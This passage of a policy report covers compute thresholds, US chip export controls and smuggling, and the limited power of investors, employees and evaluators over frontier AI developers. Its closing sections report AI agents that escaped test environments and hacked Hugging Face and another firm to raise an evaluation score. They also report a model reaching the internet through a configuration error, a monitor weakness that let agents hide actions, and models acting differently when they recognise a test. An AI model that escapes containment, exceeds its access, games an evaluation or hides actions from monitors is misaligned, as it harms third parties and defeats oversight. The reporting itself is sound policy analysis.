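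Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. Its 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Some later estimates are close to sixfold a year. The studies compare models that differ in size, data and design, and some improvements help large models more than small ones. At the slow end of Epoch's interval, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would still need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, so European law would still cover it. At the fast end, it would be far below every general threshold.

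A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because the largest developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators can't solve both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it to keep their workload manageable would exempt more of the low-compute models that match earlier frontier models, while lowering it would require them to supervise many developers whose models are no longer unusual.

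Other techniques let developers avoid the threshold without any general gain in efficiency. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Fine-tuning can add skills to a finished model or remove its safeguards with a little extra training, typically less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and \$200. California's law counts fine-tuning towards its threshold, but the added compute is too small to make much difference.

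Developers can also spend more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or choose the best of many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this might make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. It cites a test in which performance kept rising as the compute spent on running a model grew 10,000-fold, though a model as old as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more. A law could count this compute toward the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper considers a second, lower training threshold as a possible fix.

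Letting models reason for longer weakens training-compute thresholds more than it weakens compute as a chokepoint, because the extra reasoning still takes chips. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, each thinking for hours, may need a large data centre. A cloud company would notice this use even if regulators missed it because they count only training.

### Training in many places at once

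In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a large model on many scattered gaming processors. Later that year the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. The experiment showed that the method works at a modest size, but not that volunteers could match a frontier laboratory.

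Large companies have made more use of distributed training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Each site is still large and probably easy to find, but an inspector who visited only one might underestimate the project's size.

Splitting a training run between suppliers could be a greater problem. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check customers' identities only if they rented enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold. Someone who rented a tenth of that amount from each of ten companies might never have faced a check. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to compare their records, much like the clearinghouse for DNA orders, which would raise the same worries about customers'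 privacy.

### Cloud companies and electricity

A cloud company can act faster than a chip supplier, because it can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could demand an independent audit of a model before renting out the compute for a large project. They would leave the decision to a regulator, since a cloud company earns money from each customer and so has a reason to be lenient. Amazon and Google have an even stronger reason to be lenient with Anthropic, because they are its investors as well as its cloud providers.

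AI developers' alternatives also weaken this lever. OpenAI has rented computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so a refusal by one would be expensive but probably wouldn't stop its work. Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres and don't need a provider's permission to use them. A legal duty on all large cloud companies would stop developers from getting around a refusal by switching providers, but restricting developers that use their own data centres would require a rule that covers owners as well.

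Chips are useless without electricity, and by January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A large new site usually needs permission to connect to the grid, which gives local authorities some power over new sites. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this can delay new sites but doesn't affect those already running, and a developer can build in another state or generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

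Restricting electricity is also a poor way to single out dangerous work. A grid operator knows how much power a customer wants, but not whether the customer plans to train a frontier model or store hospital records. Refusing power to all such customers would slow AI, but it would also slow much other work, as the export rules on encryption slowed ordinary software.

### The dispute over controlling compute

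Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls get weaker as efficiency improves, but argue that reaching the frontier gets more expensive even as any given level of capability gets cheaper. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, a small number of companies will reach each new capability first, and governments can find them through their compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues similarly that the leading language models have consistently been those that used the most compute. On this view, regulators need to closely watch the first few developers to reach a capability and can accept losing track of those that reach it much later.

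Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, go further and compare AI chips to uranium. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is, by monitoring shipments and adding location features to the chips, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them. But those groups are unlikely to train their own frontier model. They could do more harm with stolen or published weights, which take far fewer chips to run. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognise this, since they also call for better protection of weights. They compare DNA screening with the safeguards that AI companies put on their models, not with controls on chips.

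In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) disputes the link between compute and danger. She writes that no government had explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion.

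Llama did more with less, as Hooker says, but this example is weaker than it looks because the number of weights exaggerates the difference in compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the six-operations rule gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's weights but needed about a fifth of its compute.

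Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the models developers have released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An adjusting threshold would keep the regulator's workload steadier, but it would also end scrutiny of older models once newer ones overtook them, even if the older models were still dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the broader aim of keeping powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that this policy, called nonproliferation, would be very hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of a given capability keeps falling. They also think it would concentrate power and create a single point of failure, since one leak would defeat a plan that depends on nobody else having a capable model. They would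 instead build resilience, meaning defences that still work when attackers have good AI.

The record of open models supports their first point. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and in May 2026 it still described them as "not too far behind in quality". Benchmarks may miss some differences, but a lead this short gives a government only months to prepare for a new capability. Compute controls could lengthen the lead if they also held back the developers of open models.

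Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less persuasive against a temporary limit on the largest training runs. Such a limit would only need to stop a few identifiable companies from building the next model for a while, not keep old capabilities scarce. The delay could provide some of the time needed to build resilience. For biological attacks, DNA screening is already a defence of the kind they recommend, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order no matter which AI system helped the customer design it.

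## What have export controls on AI chips achieved?

American export controls have probably deprived Chinese AI developers of a lot of computing power, but the best Chinese models still seem to be only months behind the best American ones. The controls are the largest real trial of restricting AI development by limiting access to computing power. They are an imperfect guide to restraining AI research in general, because they aim to hold back a rival state, and an American company can still buy as many chips as it can afford. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the rules, said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

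### The rules from 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with a slower chip, the H20. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them reduced versions like these, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

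BIS also tried to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. The 2022 and 2023 rules covered manufacturing equipment. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more equipment made outside the United States (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)). ASML does not ship its most advanced lithography machines to China. It still sells some older ones there and expects China to account for about 20% of its 2026 sales (Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (2026)).

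In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) reports that the rule limited each of a large group of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to about 50,000 H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal also removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

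### The H20 and H200 reversals

BIS required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, then lifted the restriction in July. Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began considering each application on its merits instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff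 as they passed through the country.

By May ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. They held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted to support domestic chipmakers and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026)). According to licence data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November, exporters had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026)). Many of those orders had not shipped, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia did sell Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

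On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully import. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Most of the overseas capacity that researchers have linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, southern Malaysia.

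Since 19 November, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for the large training run described earlier, 760 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the European Union's threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

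ChinaTalk calculates that the rule could delay the growth of China's frontier compute by about a month for every tenth of China's rented compute that it stops, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half. One obstacle is an exemption for systems that recommend products or videos. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a customer with a leading short-video platform. That customer is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Officials would have to check whether the chips at those sites were ranking videos or training a language model.

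### Location checks

At the start of December 2026, no American law required chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone had moved them to a forbidden country. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which aims to stop allies from selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

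Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check a chip's location. A server at a known site sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. A late reply is harder to interpret because the network may just be slow.

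The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to choose a method for checking where chips are. Periodic audits would meet the requirement, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrived. The industry's trade association calls the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. Location checks also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip rented out in Johor is still at the location its owner declared.

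### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or went to China, discounts that figure for error, then adjusts for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells.

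Both calculations depend heavily on guesses. The first assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, some selling a few hundred chips a year and others more than ten thousand. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs records offer a partly independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

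Court cases show how ch-smuggling works. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California computer company on charges of smuggling $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, to which American chips could then be exported without a licence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes 27 servers that left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. In another case, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. A co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

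Prosecutors usually act long after the chips have left. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reported in 2025 that BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that it found has been falling. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to that figure. By either measure, China has far less compute than the United States.

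The controls are not the only cause of this. Goldman Sachs projected that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for four large Chinese ones (Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*). Even with free trade in chips, the American companies would probably have bought most of them.

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win sympathy or state support,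 but they also paid smugglers well above the normal price.

China's production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as an H100, so those shipments equalled at most about 290,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. An estimated 26% of the chips that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

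### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute would predict. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress analysis that puts the American lead at about 6.5 months, although American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training. That advantage would normally give them a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling of compute. The analysis attributes the smaller lead to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

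Other measures of the gap between American and Chinese models are harder to convert into time. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage is not meaningful because the scale has no true zero. The scores imply that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. A joint American and British assessment of China's Kimi K3, released in July, found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks, though that result covers only one model and one kind of work. Epoch AI found that open models lag only slightly behind closed ones, which suggests a smaller gap because Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

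### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitutes?

Supporters argue that without the controls China would have more and better chips, and that the shortage has kept Chinese developers behind. Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips and a reason to use compute more efficiently. A former congressman writing in Townhall compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost sales. Trump administration officials reportedly made a similar argument for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, hoping the sales would slow the country's drive for chip independence (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*).

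The satellite comparison is imperfect because foreign companies could develop the parts they needed, while China still can't make the most advanced lithography machines or enough high-bandwidth memory. If those shortages limit Huawei's output, more orders from Chinese customers won't quickly produce more chips. Beijing had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022. But its reluctance to allow imports of the H20 and H200 supports the critics, because by the time Washington reopened sales, the Chinese government no longer wanted its companies to depend on these chips.

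Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- **Huawei's sales.** If Huawei sells every chip it can make even when Nvidia's are available, American exports add to China's compute without displacing Chinese chips. Unsold Huawei stock would support the critics.
- **The chips behind leading models.** By one count, developers trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips (WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*). ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of banned Nvidia chips in six leading models. A switch to Huawei chips for the best models would mean that substitution was working.
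- **Smuggling prices.** Smuggled chips have sold for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that premium shrank without an increase in smuggling or legal imports, Chinese alternatives would probably be improving.
- **The rental rule.** If BIS enforces it and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, compute was holding them back. American developers would have to keep their defences against distillation roughly constant for this to be a fair test.

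There is fairly strong evidence so far that export controls have reduced China's access to compute. The evidence that they have significantly delayed Chinese AI development is weaker, because distillation and published methods let Chinese developers make up some of the difference.

### A gatekeeper under commercial pressure

The American government could have enforced a stricter limit than it did. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, allowed them again, approved exports of the H200 and then restricted chip rentals. Over those months, Nvidia's political influence changed much more than China's military ambitions did, and its chief executive had a close relationship with the president.

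In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia also persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The revenue share and the tariff gave the government its own financial reason to approve sales, whereas Britain's embryo authority has no comparable stake in the research it licenses.

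ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without action. Even so, ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new rental rule, because a week after BIS issued it, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. A statute such as the AI Overwatch Act would be harder for one administration to reverse, though Congress can be lobbied too.

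A limit on all frontier training would face stronger opposition than the present controls. American chipmakers lose some sales under these controls, but American AI developers benefit because they get more of the chips and have weaker competitors. Those developers would have good reason to oppose a limit that applied to them.

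## Can investors, employees, publishers or outside evaluators hold back frontier AI?

Investors, employees, publishers and outside evaluators can change how a developer works and sometimes delay a release, but none can currently refuse permission to train or release a frontier model. In the most visible case of restraint in 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced work several times after its AI systems broke out of closed environments, and each time it decided for itself when to resume.

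### What restraint was there to restore?

AI developers never shared a limit as firm as the one against cloning a child. The earliest candidate for such a limit is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and held back the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November. By then two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy. OpenAI had delayed its own model by nine months, but other laboratories had never agreed to do the same.

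The pledges that followed came closer to a shared limit. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic later counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety plans of some kind.

These promises depended on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly admit the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Restoring restraint in AI therefore mostly means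 restoring promises that companies made about their own conduct and then openly withdrew.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Public funders have little leverage over frontier AI because they provide so little of its funding. The National Science Foundation, which paid for some of the early work on public-key cryptography, has a budget of about $9 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would invest $764 billion in AI this year.

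The American government is also a customer, but it has used that position to oppose restraint. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Private investors could in principle attach safety conditions to their money, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, once had a formal say over deployment. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, which had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. The board had no say over training. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft itself had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

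Ordinary shareholders will have less influence still. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, despite a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The co-founders were to keep most of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. This lets the company turn down profitable business on safety grounds, but it also leaves shareholders unable to insist on more caution. Under the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, its directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important condition of the restructuring.

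Lenders and suppliers are more likely to oppose a long pause than to demand one. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue had risen 47% in three months, but a company with these commitments needs it to keep growing.

Insurers have a better reason to care, because they lose money when something goes wrong. They could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire global insurance industry might lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Vesti.bg's *Спешен въпрос за 2 трилиона долара и края на света*, a Bulgarian account. If nobody insures the worst case, no insurer can set terms for covering it. A developer also can't pay out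 more than it is worth, so the largest possible harms would fall mostly on other people. Neither the developer nor an insurer therefore has a full financial reason to prevent them.

### Publishing the weights

Journals have less leverage over frontier developers than over virologists, who need them for credit. A developer can sell a model without publishing anything about how it works, and leading developers already keep most of their methods secret from competitors.

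Releasing a model's weights is the closer parallel to publishing a dangerous paper, but it is more drastic. A reader of the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory, materials and skill, whereas someone who downloads weights has the finished product, and the developer can't take it back.

In February 2023 Meta tried limited release, giving the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. This was similar to Enemark's proposal to share flu papers only with named recipients. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. A website that hosts models can refuse a file but can't remove copies elsewhere, so only the developer can be sure of stopping a release.

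In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed an open model to run more safety tests because nobody could recall the weights once they were public, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison 2026).

### What employees have done

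AI researchers are hard to replace, so they have some power when they act together. They showed this most strongly in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. He was back within five days. The board they defeated had a duty to put the company's mission before profit, and many of the employees had been about to sell shares.

Employees have also tried to impose limits. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but other contractors took over the work. In 2026, after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's demands. TechRadar reported that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

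The largest campaign for a slowdown followed a security failure. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment. To score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents had then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

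The signatories included senior executives, such as OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work, which probably made it easier for their employers to agree. OpenAI accepted that the world might at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace after researchers left his company and warned publicly about existential threats. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The employees therefore helped change what executives were willing to say, but it is harder to show that they slowed any training.

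Speaking to outsiders can also be risky. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Even if the dismissals were justified, they gave remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

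Employees' bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of their work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but if the true figure is even a fraction of that, a developer could keep going with far fewer employees.

### Evaluators can look but cannot refuse

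Like an ethics committee, outside evaluators examine a project's risks on behalf of people who can't do so themselves, but they don't have a committee's power to withhold approval. Most are small nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, though the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government.

When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a general method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It released the model even though AISI had not been able to test the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

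On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to match this with "employee-like access". Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one evaluator, METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information. Other evaluators get less, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a bottom tier that cannot publish without Anthropic's permission.

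Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Hospital ethics committees also often include people who work for the hospital, though those members don't usually sell its products.

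OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors:

- Apollo has six people there for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises its right to explain publicly the limits on its work.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR proposed.
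- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

None of the four has access to the company's internal Slack messages, and assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Judging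 by the published terms, he seems to be right about the access. Mowshowitz adds that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

Even with wide access, an evaluator can produce a report that readers have to take on trust. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. He Jiankui's hospital committee had less information than METR, but it had the power to refuse.

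Giving evaluators a veto would not make their tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the specific settings of the test. Some of Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they appeared to recognise an evaluation. An evaluator with a veto would often have to decide whether to block or approve a model on weak evidence.

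### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer will stop work that it wants to do.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Until it had assessed each workload; many were still on hold in mid-August |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The attack, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability | Two weeks |
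| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold in mid-August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant expense and delay, and that new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

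During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

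Anthropic also limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and told investors that this might have cost it short-term revenue.

### How far competition allows restraint to go

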